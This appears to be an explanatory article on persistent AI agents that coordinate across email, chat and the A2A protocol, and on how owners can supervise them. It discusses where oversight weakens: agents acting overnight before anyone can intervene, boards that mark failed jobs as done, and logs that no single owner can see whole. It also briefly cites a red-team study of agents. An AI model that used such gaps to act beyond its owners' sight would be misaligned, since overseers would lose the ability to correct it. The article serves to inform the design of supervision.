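# AI agents that coordinate with each other across services, and how people can supervise them

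## What is an agent that lives across services, and what exactly is forecast?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and acts with tools over many steps. It can send an email or run code, look at the result and continue, whereas a chatbot stops after writing an answer. Early agents mostly ran for the length of one task. Newer ones run day and night, hold their own accounts on several online services, keep notes from week to week and can write to other agents. Many researchers and AI companies expect such agents to coordinate with each other routinely, and faster than the people responsible for them can follow.

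A doctoral student's agent might have its own email address, cloud machine and account on the chat service Discord. At 2:40 in the morning, the agent of the student's professor emails it. While sorting new papers for the professor's morning digest, the professor's agent has found one that looks very close to the student's thesis, and it asks whether the draft already deals with it. The student's agent searches the draft, finds no mention of the paper, downloads it, adds a comment in the margin, clears an hour in the student's calendar and replies with a meeting time. The professor's agent accepts. At seven, the student and the professor each get a two-line message about it.

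The case is invented, but it closely resembles an example in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a current practice in which a professor reads an agent's daily updates and questions students manually, and a student has an AI draft the answer, edits it and sends it back. Chugh, Singh and colleagues want to make it possible for the professor's agent to ask the student's agent directly, and for both people to hear about it at the end.

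The student is the agent's *owner*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who can change or revoke its permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for a February 2026 experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email, Discord and their own cloud machines. The paper adds that a displayed name doesn't prove authority, so someone who goes by the owner's name on Discord is still a non-owner. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for noticing what an agent does and for correcting or stopping it. The owner of a personal agent is usually also its supervisor, but when a company owns the agent, an employee has to supervise it.

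A *service* is a separate online system in which the agent has an account or permission, such as email, Slack or a code repository. A *shared channel* is any place where several agents can read what the others write, such as a group chat, forum, file or task board. Two agents can therefore coordinate through a shared file or task board without addressing messages to each other. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools, a schedule and connections to messaging channels.

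### How a persistent agent runs

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the persistence has to come from the harness. For example, OpenClaw, the open-source harness used in the February experiment, has a central process called the gateway, which connects a model the owner chooses to messaging channels, a folder of files, tools such as a command line, and a scheduler.

An agent works in turns. Between turns, it is more or less a folder of text and a timer. When something triggers a turn, the gateway assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, such as an inbox search, the gateway runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs no more tool calls.

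The folder holds AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona and limits), USER.md (facts about the owner) and MEMORY.md (long-term notes), along with dated logs and a few smaller files. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, the gateway copied the instruction files into the prompt at every turn and left MEMORY.md out of group conversations. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* describes the current version, which loads the files on the first turn of each new session, into the standing text that precedes the conversation. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the laboratory behind the experiment, explains that plain text files shape the agent's behaviour, so anyone who edits the files changes the agent without compiling any code. In the February set-up, the agent could also rewrite its own operating instructions, so an owner could not assume that the rules they wrote still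 applied.

Several things can start a turn. The best known is the periodic check-in, which OpenClaw called the heartbeat. An older version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a prompt that goes to the agent every 30 minutes by default, with instructions to follow a checklist. The first item on the sample checklist is to scan the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code, which the gateway drops, so the owner sees nothing. The check-ins continue through the night unless the owner sets active hours.

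OpenClaw has since merged the heartbeat into its general scheduler. First-time setup now creates an ordinary job named "Proactive check", according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. It too runs every 30 minutes by default, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner by direct message. Hermes, another harness, has a similar recurring prompt that also stays silent when there is nothing to report, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

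Scheduled jobs run at exact times ("send a morning briefing at 7") and can run in a fresh session, apart from the agent's main conversation. OpenClaw's *Automation* also covers webhooks, which let a signal from another system start a job, and standing orders, which give an agent permanent authority over a defined programme of work. According to the same guide, scheduled jobs always left a task record but heartbeat turns never did, which matters to anyone reconstructing a night's events. Since the change, these check-ins have had a run history like any other job.

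A chat message also starts a turn when it arrives. An email can too, if the owner has connected the inbox to a trigger; otherwise it waits until the next check-in. If the student's and the professor's agents both found their mail only at half-hourly check-ins, each message would wait about 15 minutes on average, and an exchange of ten messages would take about two and a half hours. With triggers on both sides, the same exchange could take only a few minutes. A later version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* set a minimum gap of 30 seconds between certain event-driven turns, and gave an ordinary turn up to 48 hours to finish by default.

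An owner who wakes up and steps in can end the current run by sending a bare "stop". By default, OpenClaw feeds an ordinary message, such as "leave Thursday free", into the run without ending it. Any tool already running continues, and the gateway checks for the new message before it launches more tools or calls the model again. Even an attentive owner's correction therefore has to wait for that check, and the model then has to act on it. Owners who want every new message to abort the run can change the setting.

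These mechanisms don't guarantee that an agent will act on its own. In the February experiment, scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, people started most of the actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act independently. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bugs explain part of this, but the agents did not become much more independent after the researchers fixed the set-up.

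### One owner or several

The phrase "multi-agent system" covers three arrangements that pose quite different problems for a supervisor.

In the most common usage, an *orchestrator* divides a task and *subagents* carry out the parts. The student's agent might start five subagents to read five papers at once and then merge their notes. All of them work for the student, under one chain of command, and many exist only until the job ends. OpenClaw records the subagents that an agent starts in a ledger that the owner can inspect.

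*Peer agents* interact without a fixed hierarchy, though they may have the same owner. Two of the agents in the February experiment, Doug and Mira, belonged to the same person but ran on differently configured machines. Doug had worked out how to download research papers, with some human help, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira. The instructions failed at first because Mira's machine had no browser and the paper archive classified it as a robot. The two agents exchanged error reports and suggestions until an alternative address worked. Neither agent was in charge, but their owner could have read both sides of the conversation and switched off both machines.

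At 2:40 in the morning nobody is in that position, because the student and the professor can each revoke the permissions of only their own agent and read only that agent's private files. Chugh and colleagues call a collection of such agents an "agentic society". Its members act for independent people or organisations, on tasks with real consequences, without stopping for human approval. They partly compete, because the people behind them want somewhat different things. Here, the professor wants an early meeting and the student wants to finish the chapter first. The term excludes products that run a team of agents for one user. Chugh and colleagues also distinguish the *personal harness*, which manages an agent's private context and its dealings with its owner, from a *social harness*, which would manage its dealings with everyone else's agents. They think the social harness still has to be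 built.

Agents in a hierarchy can have different owners. One company's agent could hire another company's agent to do part of a job, and the two would look like an orchestrator and its subagent. A useful test of ownership is who could switch off each agent. If one person could switch off all of them, the system has a single owner, no matter how many agents it includes.

### In the loop and on the loop

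A *human in the loop* must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a *human on the loop* watches the agent act and may intervene. An owner can mix the two, for instance by requiring approval for payments but not for calendar changes.

The student in the example was asleep, so they were in neither position. The seven o'clock message only reported what the agent had already done. That may be enough for a calendar entry, which the student can undo, but it is useless for an email that has already disclosed something. Descriptions of agent products tend to blur the difference between supervising an agent and hearing from it afterward. A dashboard puts a person on the loop only if the person is looking at it, understands what it shows and can act before the damage is done.

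At check-ins, the agent judges whether anything needs attention and reports it if so. An owner who relies on those reports is depending on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Shapira and colleagues place their own agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy borrowed from the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, while one at level 3 can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

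### The four claims

"Agents will coordinate across services faster than people can follow" sounds like one prediction. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence.

*Presence* is the claim that the same agent keeps its accounts, memory and schedule for weeks or months and acts across several services without a person prompting each step. Activity logs covering months would support this claim, especially if they show actions that no person started. Download figures and registered accounts are weak support because an owner can install an agent and forget it within days. The claim would be weaker if most owners switched their agents off, if services closed the accounts, or if the agents stayed on but did little until somebody typed to them.

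*Contact* is the claim that agents routinely message each other. Evidence for it would be messages between agents in which the reply changes what the recipient does next. A forum full of agents' posts that no other agent acts on would be poor evidence, as would a demonstration that lasts only while its organisers keep prompting. The claim would also fail if agents did their business through ordinary websites and databases, for example by booking a table on a restaurant's booking page instead of messaging the restaurant's agent.

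*Crossing owners* adds the claim that agents do this for different people and organisations. Evidence for it has to show who controls each end, which is hard because an account name does not reveal an owner and one person can run a hundred accounts. Logs from two firms whose agents settle orders or appointments with each other would be enough. The claim would fail if most agent-to-agent traffic turned out to be orchestrators messaging their own subagents, or if companies refused messages from outside agents. The claim about contact would still hold in both cases.

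*Pace* is the claim that agents act faster than people can supervise them. Testing it requires knowing how quickly supervisors respond as well as how quickly agents work. The relevant measure is *exposure*, the number of actions agents take between the moment something goes wrong and the moment a supervisor stops it. Suppose the student's agent makes a mistake at 2:40 and then acts once a minute. If the student finds out at seven and stops it then, the exposure is 260 actions. If an alarm wakes the student, who stops the agent at 2:50, the exposure is ten actions. Records of incidents that continued for hundreds of actions while a supervisor was on duty would support the claim. Evidence that supervisors regularly caught errors while they were still easy to undo would count against it.

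Crossing owners requires some contact, but otherwise the claims can easily hold separately. A million agents could each look after one inbox for years without ever exchanging a message, which is presence alone. Subagents that exist for ten minutes have plenty of contact but almost no presence. Pace doesn't require a second agent, since one coding agent can change more files in an afternoon than its owner will read in a week.

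Contact can also be slow. In one trial in the February experiment, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. One of them set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages from the other. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is at most about 5,000 words a day, which would take a person about twenty minutes to read.

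## Why would agents deal with each other directly instead of through people?

Ash and Flux kept up their exchange because a researcher had told them to, but the forecast that agents will commonly deal with each other directly needs a better reason. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team made one of the boldest versions of this forecast in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The team wrote that interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber both those between people and those between people and agents before anyone understands how to make them go well. It calls this future "easy to imagine and hard to slow", but discusses it for only one paragraph before turning to experiments.

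The full argument comes from several groups of researchers and runs roughly as follows. Much work involves more than one person or company. Once each of them has an agent, the people carrying messages between the agents are the slowest part of the job, and letting the agents talk directly is cheaper. AI companies train their models to work in groups, so the agents get good at it, and competition then pushes out the people who remain in the middle. The steps don't all support the same claim, and someone can accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

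### People as the slow step

Agents already finish many individual tasks far faster than people. Chugh and colleagues at the University of Washington argue that tasks with several parties won't speed up as much until the parties' agents coordinate on their own, because people read slowly and can keep up only so many relationships at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that the professor and the student need four messages to settle the question about the thesis. An agent takes two minutes to prepare each message, which then waits half an hour for a person to read it and pass it on. The exchange takes 128 minutes. Making the agents twice as fast would cut that to 124 minutes, while taking the people out would cut it to eight.

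Under Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of a job's time can't shrink, improving the rest can't make the whole job more than 1/*s* times faster. People account for 120 of the 128 minutes here, so even infinitely fast agents would speed up the exchange by only 7%. As agents improve, people account for more of the remaining delay, and an owner gains more by removing people from the exchange.

This is a good argument for letting agents deal with each other directly, but a weaker one for letting them go as fast as they can. If the agents settle everything between themselves and a person approves only the result, the exchange takes 38 minutes, which still saves most of the time. Some of the half-hour waits may also be useful. The student who edits an AI's draft before sending it may be working out whether the new paper threatens the thesis, and the professor may have asked so that the student would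 think about it.

### Why not one agent with all the facts?

Chugh and colleagues concede that a single agent with everybody's calendar could have solved each of the scheduling problems they gave to groups. In Anthropic's tests, a single agent with all the relevant facts chose the right option in close to 100% of cases. When the team scattered those facts among four agents, groups chose it in 17% to about 85% of cases, depending on the model.

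If all the agents have the same owner, the owner can often follow this advice. A company can keep its information in one shared store that any agent can read, so the agents have little need to talk to each other. The reasons for using several agents anyway are mostly speed and volume. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) makes this case with the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. On Anthropic's internal test, it beat a single agent by 90.2%, and working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Parallel work also saves working memory, because an agent that does five subtasks in a row still holds the first four when it reaches the fifth, whereas each of five subagents holds only its own.

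The group used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, and Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to the extra tokens. In August 2025, splitting those tokens among several agents made sense because models got confused by very long texts, but that reason has since weakened. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the company's previous model. Using several agents can still save time, but only on work that divides well. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of models scale according to the classical laws of distributed computing, so the structure of the task determines how much extra agents help.

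A single agent is much less practical when the work involves more than one owner. The student's agent can read an unfinished thesis, and the professor's agent may hold notes on other students. Neither person would want to give all of that to the other's agent. They could both trust a third agent run by the university, which might work for calendars. Two companies negotiating a price would have a harder time finding an agent they would both trust with their limits. The objection is therefore stronger against an orchestrator with many subagents than against agents with different owners, who need separate agents for reasons unrelated to performance.

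### When a form is enough

Economists who expect an "agentic economy" start from the effort that communication takes. People stay with a mediocre accountant partly because they would have to explain their finances to a new one. Businesses have reduced their own effort with web forms and telephone menus, which often move the work to the customer. If the customer has an agent that knows their finances, and every accountant has an agent that can answer questions, the customer can approach fifty accountants as easily as one. Because the buyer and seller are different parties, this is the most direct argument for agents with different owners to deal with each other.

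Direct contact isn't always efficient, though. Anthropic points out that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. A human team may sensibly spend a morning in meetings to avoid a month of misdirected work, but an agent could often do the job itself in the time it takes to brief another agent. Agents can also exchange far more messages than a task needs. In one of the Washington group's tests, two agents running GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages to book one meeting, largely because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after the booking.

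A more basic objection is that the other side may not need an agent at all. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's ability to fill in online forms and update customer records using the same screens as a person. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how the previous generation of models writes small programs to call tools and process the results, with fewer trips back through the model. An agent that orders printer paper needs a price list and an order form, and having to talk to a sales agent would only slow it down.

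The economists' answer is that a form can express only what the business anticipated. A caterer's website typically has a contact form, after which somebody rings the customer to ask about allergies, the kitchen and the budget. An agent for the caterer could have that conversation immediately. The professor's question about the thesis draft doesn't fit a form either. This seems right, but it gives agents a reason to talk only where requests are unusual or terms are negotiable, and most routine purchases, such as printer paper, involve neither. How much contact to expect depends on how much business involves such requests or terms.

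### Platforms that keep agents out

A buyer's agent also needs access to websites, and some have reason to refuse it. Many websites earn money from advertisements, which an agent can ignore, and a shop that controls what customers see first gains little from an agent that reads every listing. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that could shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that such an agent must identify itself and respect a shop's decision to exclude it. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's own permissions. If Amazon's view prevails, each service will be able to exclude an agent even when its owner has authorized it.

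Platforms can also create their own closed markets for agents. In March 2025, Meta introduced free AI agents for business pages on Facebook and Instagram, but only people using Meta's platforms could reach them. App stores work similarly. Closed markets have advantages because the operator can screen out fraudulent sellers, settle disputes and perhaps insure customers against an agent's mistakes.

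The economists also see pressure against closed platforms, because if an agent can compare ten platforms as easily as one, customers have less reason to stay with a platform that shuts their agents out. Nobody yet knows which pressure will be stronger. In a closed market, agents with different owners could still deal with each other, but only inside one company's system. The operator could read both sides of the conversation and suspend either agent, which neither the student nor the professor could do at 2:40 in the morning.

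### What became of Epoch's prediction

In August 2025, most groups of agents followed hand-written instructions. The prompt for Claude Research, for example, specified the subagents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI expected such instructions to disappear because developers would train models to make these choices, just as the once popular prompt "let's think step by step" had disappeared. It wrote that it wouldn't be surprised to see major announcements of models explicitly trained to coordinate "in the next year or two", meaning by August 2027.

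The training method would be reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, dividing the work differently each time, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. But it is hard to tell which choices those were. If five subagents contribute to a good report, the reward for the report doesn't show whether the third one helped or whether the orchestrator should have started only two.

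Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed public evidence up to 4 May 2026 and found one clear case of a company training a model to coordinate agents. The Chinese company Moonshot disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents at a time, and K2.6 raised the limit to 300. OpenAI and Anthropic had described products in which many coding agents work in parallel, including an experiment in which sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together, but neither had disclosed whether it trained models specifically to coordinate.

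The evidence since then is mostly indirect. GPT-5.6, released in July, has a setting called "ultra" that runs four agents in parallel by default. This setting raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test, from 88.8% to 91.9%, but used more tokens. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the model's training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents that model as the company's "strongest lead agent", but a model can become good at leading through general training. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) mentions in passing that Olam Labs builds multi-agent environments for frontier laboratories, which could use them for training or for testing.

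Epoch AI was right about the products. Groups of agents are now a standard feature, and the orchestrator often chooses their make-up. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, defines an "agent swarm" as a group of subagents that the orchestrator creates during the task, picking the role, model and tools of each. Epoch AI's prediction about training has publicly come true at Moonshot and remains plausible but unconfirmed at the largest American laboratories. A default of four agents also somewhat resembles the fixed numbers that Epoch AI expected to go away.

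Researchers outside those laboratories are also training groups of agents, some with no orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents bid for each turn and the highest bidder acts. In a crafting game, an agent called Smith won a turn with a bid of 0.8 and built a crafting table. The agents learned both how to bid and how to act, and the group did better than a single model trained for the same work. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), Hugging Face offers a training example for small models that costs roughly $50 to run, but warns that multi-agent systems are hard to get working.

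All this supports direct contact mainly among agents with the same owner. Epoch AI says it was writing mostly about agents from one provider or user, and it calls the longer-term picture, with competing interests, much more uncertain. Kimi K2.6 came with a preview of groups that mix agents from different vendors, but one person could own all the agents in such a group. Google research comes closer to testing agents that don't know each other. According to VentureBeat, agents that trained against a varied pool of other agents learned to cooperate, and did better when they had no information about the agents they faced.

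Zhang's survey divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among the 84 works in the collection, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. If training makes models better at starting and directing subagents but not at stopping, supervisors will have more problems to catch.

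### Will owners give up approval?

The last step of the argument is about competition. Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and agents, and others to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. This step supports the argument about pace most directly, since it removes the person who approved the result in the 38-minute version of the thesis exchange. It also has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's experiments are about how agents behave in groups, and none tests whether businesses that keep a human approver lose customers.

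Owners have a reason to keep approving their agents' decisions, because they may have to pay for mistakes. A company that could be bound by a bad contract will want somebody to read it before its agent accepts, even if a rival answers faster. Current products allow for this. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding product, GPT-6 Astra can ask its owner a question and keep working on tasks that don't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

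That arrangement removes much of the burden of keeping a person involved, which weakens the competitive argument. It also relies on the model to identify which decisions are consequential. An owner who approves every payment but never sees the messages that led to it controls the money, but not what the agent disclosed or promised.

Competitive pressure will also be much stronger in some markets than in others. A couple choosing a caterer for a wedding next June will not care whether the quote arrives in eight minutes or 38. But when agents compete for the last seats on a flight, or for a job that goes to the first acceptable bid, an owner who takes half an hour to approve each offer will lose. The owner can still keep some control by setting a price limit before the bidding starts and letting the agent bid within it.

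## How do agents on different services find and message each other?

Before an agent can bid for a job or ask about a thesis, it needs somewhere to send its message and a format the receiving agent can read. It can use a protocol written for agents or a channel people already use, such as email or group chat.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has the widest industry support. More than 150 organisations back it, including direct competitors, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation. According to Techzine, the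 Agentic AI Foundation has a Governing Board, which handles strategy and budget, and a Technical Committee.

In A2A, the agent that asks for something is the *client* and the agent that does the work is the *server*. The client sees only what the server sends back, not the server's model, memory or tools. An agent can be the server in one exchange and the client in the next.

Suppose the student's agent has the web domain of the professor's agent and needs to request a meeting. It first fetches the *agent card*, a file called agent-card.json that is stored at the same path on every domain. The card gives the agent's name, its skills (such as "arrange a meeting"), the ways a caller can log in, and one or more addresses in order of preference.

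A skill is only a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples, so the student's agent has to judge whether it fits the request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system whose orchestrator tries keyword rules first and lets its model choose from the cards if no rule matches. A2A also has no standard directory, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, so an agent that doesn't know the professor's domain has to find it in somebody's catalogue or ask a person.

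The student's agent must obtain a login credential outside A2A and attach it to every request. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the server to check the credential each time, so someone on the professor's side must decide in advance whom to let in. A JavaScript sample in Ghumare's guide skips the check and accepts anyone, which is fine for a demonstration on one machine.

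The student's agent can now send a *message*, which may contain text, a file, a link or structured data. The professor's agent can answer a simple question with another message. For longer work, it opens a *task*, which has an ID and a state. The task starts as "submitted", moves to "working" and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". It can also pause as "input required" when the professor's agent needs more information, or as "authorization required" when that agent needs a credential or somebody's approval.

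These pauses are the main point in the protocol where a person can step in. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops to ask for authorization before restarting a payments service. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent. The client may also answer the request itself, so the protocol doesn't guarantee that a person sees it.

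Results come back as *artifacts*, such as a document or a list of free times. Developers are not supposed to put results in ordinary messages, because the server may not keep every message in the task's history.

The client can follow a long task by requesting its state at intervals, holding a connection open for a stream of updates, or registering an address where the server can send them. Several clients can follow the same task, so a supervisor's dashboard could also follow it if the server gives it access. A client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some status messages.

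The client can also ask the server to cancel a task, but the A2A specification doesn't guarantee that this will work. If an owner tells the student's agent to stop, any task it has already given to the professor's agent continues until it finishes or somebody cancels it.

### How MCP differs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The student's agent might use MCP to read the student's calendar and A2A to ask the professor's agent for a time. A calendar tool performs a defined operation and returns the result, whereas the professor's agent might ask a question, refuse, or wait until the professor is awake.

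*Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) illustrates the difference with two friends who want to see the same concert. If their agents have only tools, each finds a good ticket, but the friends sit in different sections. If the agents can also message each other, they can agree on a section before they buy.

MCP and A2A partly overlap. MCP's July 2026 revision has an optional extension for long-running tasks that looks a little like A2A. Two agents can also coordinate by using MCP to write to the same task board, and an owner who counts only A2A traffic would miss this.

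### Channels that need no agent protocol

Agents can message each other without A2A if they have accounts on the same service. In a group chat, every member can read every message, and a new message can start a turn for every agent at once. Email reaches only the people and agents it is addressed to, and anyone who replies can leave somebody off. Neither requires agent cards or separate client and server roles for the agents, and the people involved already know how to read both.

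Shared files are more awkward because agents aren't notified when a file changes. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill point out in *The Agent Board* (2026) that an agent waiting for a change has to keep checking, and each check requires a call to the model. In their simulation, an agent that checked on a 24-hour job every 15 minutes and kept its whole history used about 152,000 tokens. When a plain script called the agent once, at the end of the job, the total was 212 tokens.

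Hunt and colleagues work at Corvic AI, whose own solution is a task board much like the ones human teams use. Each card has a few exact fields, such as its topic, status and assigned agents, plus free text that only people and language models read. An agent posts a card, sets a watch on it and ends its turn. When somebody updates the card, the board starts a new turn for the agent. This used 923 tokens for the 24-hour job, more than the script did, but it leaves a card that people and other agents can read. Hunt and colleagues want agents from other companies to post to such boards too, though they say no vendor offers this yet.

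Every update to a card on the board replaces the whole card, so if two agents update the same card at the same moment, the later version erases the earlier one and the board doesn't detect the conflict. Code repositories handle this better. Git, the most common system for them, normally rejects an upload if somebody else has changed the same branch in the meantime, and the agent has to merge the two versions before trying again.

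A board can also be wrong about what happened. In one Corvic workspace, agents handed 16 jobs to other agents, and three of the jobs ended in errors. The board showed all 16 as "done" because the system marks a job done whenever the worker stops, even if it stopped because of an error. A supervisor who read only the status column would have missed the three failures.

### Three agents arrange a meeting

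Suppose the student now needs an hour with the professor and an examiner from another university. Each of the three owns one agent. All three people are free on Wednesday at two and on Thursday at three, but no agent has the other two people's schedules.

With A2A, the student's agent acts as the client and deals with the other two separately.

| Step | Message | Agents that can read it | Where a person would learn of it |
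|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student's agent asks the professor's agent which of the two times would suit | Student's and professor's | Only in the agents' logs |
| 2 | The student's agent asks the examiner's agent the same question | Student's and examiner's | Only in the agents' logs |
| 3 | The professor's agent answers that both times suit | Student's and professor's | Only in the agents' logs |
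| 4 | The examiner's agent answers that both times suit | Student's and examiner's | Only in the agents' logs |
| 5 | The student's agent asks the professor's agent to book Thursday | Student's and professor's | Only in the agents' logs |
| 6 | The student's agent asks the examiner's agent to book Thursday | Student's and examiner's | Only in the agents' logs |
| 7 | The professor's agent confirms the booking | Student's and professor's | The professor's calendar and morning digest |
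| 8 | The examiner's agent reports that it needs authorization | Student's and examiner's | The examiner gets a separate request to approve the meeting |
| 9 | The examiner's agent confirms, once the examiner has approved | Student's and examiner's | The examiner's calendar; the student's seven o'clock message |

This works because one agent makes the decision, but it also means that only the student's agent has seen the messages from both of the other agents. If it told the professor's agent that the examiner had insisted on Thursday, the professor's agent could check only by contacting the examiner's agent itself. Checking this way is easy with three agents, which form three pairs, but harder with ten, which form 45.

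A refusal at step 8 would come after the professor's agent had booked Thursday. A completed A2A task accepts no further messages, so the student's agent would have to open a new task to undo the booking. The professor might see the meeting appear and then disappear without learning why.

Now suppose the three agents share a group channel instead. The agents and any owner who has joined can read every message. Each new message starts a turn for the professor's and the examiner's agents, which take 40 and 45 seconds to reply. The student's agent asks its question and then waits for the other two to agree.

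| Time | Message | What the sender had read when it started the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40:00 | The student's agent asks whether Wednesday or Thursday is better | Nothing |
| 2:40:40 | The professor's agent proposes Wednesday | The student's agent's question |
| 2:40:45 | The examiner's agent proposes Thursday | The student's agent's question |
| 2:41:25 | The professor's agent gives way, accepts Thursday and books it | The question and both proposals |
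| 2:41:30 | The examiner's agent gives way, accepts Wednesday and books it | The question and both proposals |

The chat service has delivered all five messages to everyone in the right order, but the professor and the examiner now have different meetings in their calendars because each agent gave way to the other.

The order of the messages shows when each agent posted, but not what it had read when it started writing. At 2:40:45 the examiner's agent appears to reject Wednesday, but it had not yet seen anybody propose it. A2A's streams have the same limitation. The specification requires every client that follows a task to receive the same events in the same order, but an agent may still be writing a reply based on earlier events.

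More agents make this worse. If the other members of a channel together post *r* messages a minute and a turn takes *d* minutes, an agent misses an average of *r* × *d* messages per reply. In a channel of ten agents that each post every two minutes, the other nine post 4.5 messages a minute, so an agent that takes 40 seconds to reply misses an average of three. By default, OpenClaw feeds new messages into a turn in progress, which would reduce this number, but messages that arrive while the model is writing its final answer still come too late.

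An owner who had the channel open at 2:41 could have corrected this with one sentence. At seven, the professor's agent reports a meeting on Thursday and the examiner's agent reports one on Wednesday. Each message looks fine by itself, so someone has to compare the two or scroll back through the channel to find the mistake. Capable agents might well notice and fix the mismatch on their next turn, but the channel doesn't require them to.

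The simplest remedy is to let one agent choose the time, as the student's agent did in the A2A version. A channel could also reject a message if anything has changed since its author last read the channel, much as Git does with uploads. Hunt and colleagues suggest a similar check to stop two agents from claiming the same card. In a busy channel, though, a slow agent might have to rewrite its message so often that it never posts.

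### What a connection does not supply

A working connection does not prove whom an agent represents. Version 1.0 supports signed agent cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as "cryptographic identity verification". But according to Ghumare's guide on the foundation's own website, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it, and the client still has to decide whether to trust that holder. AGNTCY says a signature can also confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. For the examiner's agent, that would point to the other university, but it would not show that the examiner had set up the agent or allowed it to book meetings.

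An A2A message also has no field for the agent's owner, though it has one for whether the client or the server sent it, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Developers can add information about the owner themselves, but both sides then have to agree on what it means and why they should believe it. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks should handle this information directly, including on whose behalf an agent is acting and with what authority. The white paper is a research agenda, so agents can't yet rely on networks to do this.

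A connection also doesn't give agents shared rules about who speaks when. Corvic provides these rules in written instructions, which might allow only a planning agent to assign cards. The board doesn't enforce the rules, and agents follow them only because they are in their prompts. One company can put the same rules in all its agents' prompts, but the student, the professor and the examiner would have to agree on the rules first, and each could then check only their own agent's instructions.

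Finally, no single record covers everything the agents did. In the IBM system, each agent writes its own log, so Siddharth and colleagues have to join several logs to follow one request, even though one company runs all the agents. Ghumare advises developers to label log entries with A2A's task ID and context ID, which groups related tasks. But in the meeting example, the professor's agent and the examiner's agent would normally each generate their own IDs, and only the student's agent would know that the two sets belong together. The group channel keeps all the messages in one place, but it doesn't show what each agent had read before it replied or what it then did in its owner's calendar. To find out why the examiner turned up on Wednesday, somebody would need all three agents' logs, but each owner can open only their own agent's log.

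## How much do agents already coordinate?

Closed logs also make it hard to tell how often agents deal with each other. Outsiders can't count the messages between other people's agents, so they rely on figures that companies choose to publish, interviews with businesses and a public forum. This evidence is fairly good on whether agents are in use, patchy on whether they interact with each other, and poor on whether they interact with agents that belong to other owners.

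### Millions of agents that stay on

The best count of persistent agents comes from Meta, which released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them, about 2.5 million, used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, but people mostly use it to shop, and the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, purchase volume was so high that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

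Zuckerberg gave these figures on an earnings call, where a chief executive has good legal reasons not to misstate them. But none of the agents was more than about six weeks old, and daily use measures how often people turn to Muse, whereas presence depends on what the agent does without being asked. An owner might chat with Muse every day and never let it act alone, or ignore the app for a week while the agent keeps working in the background.

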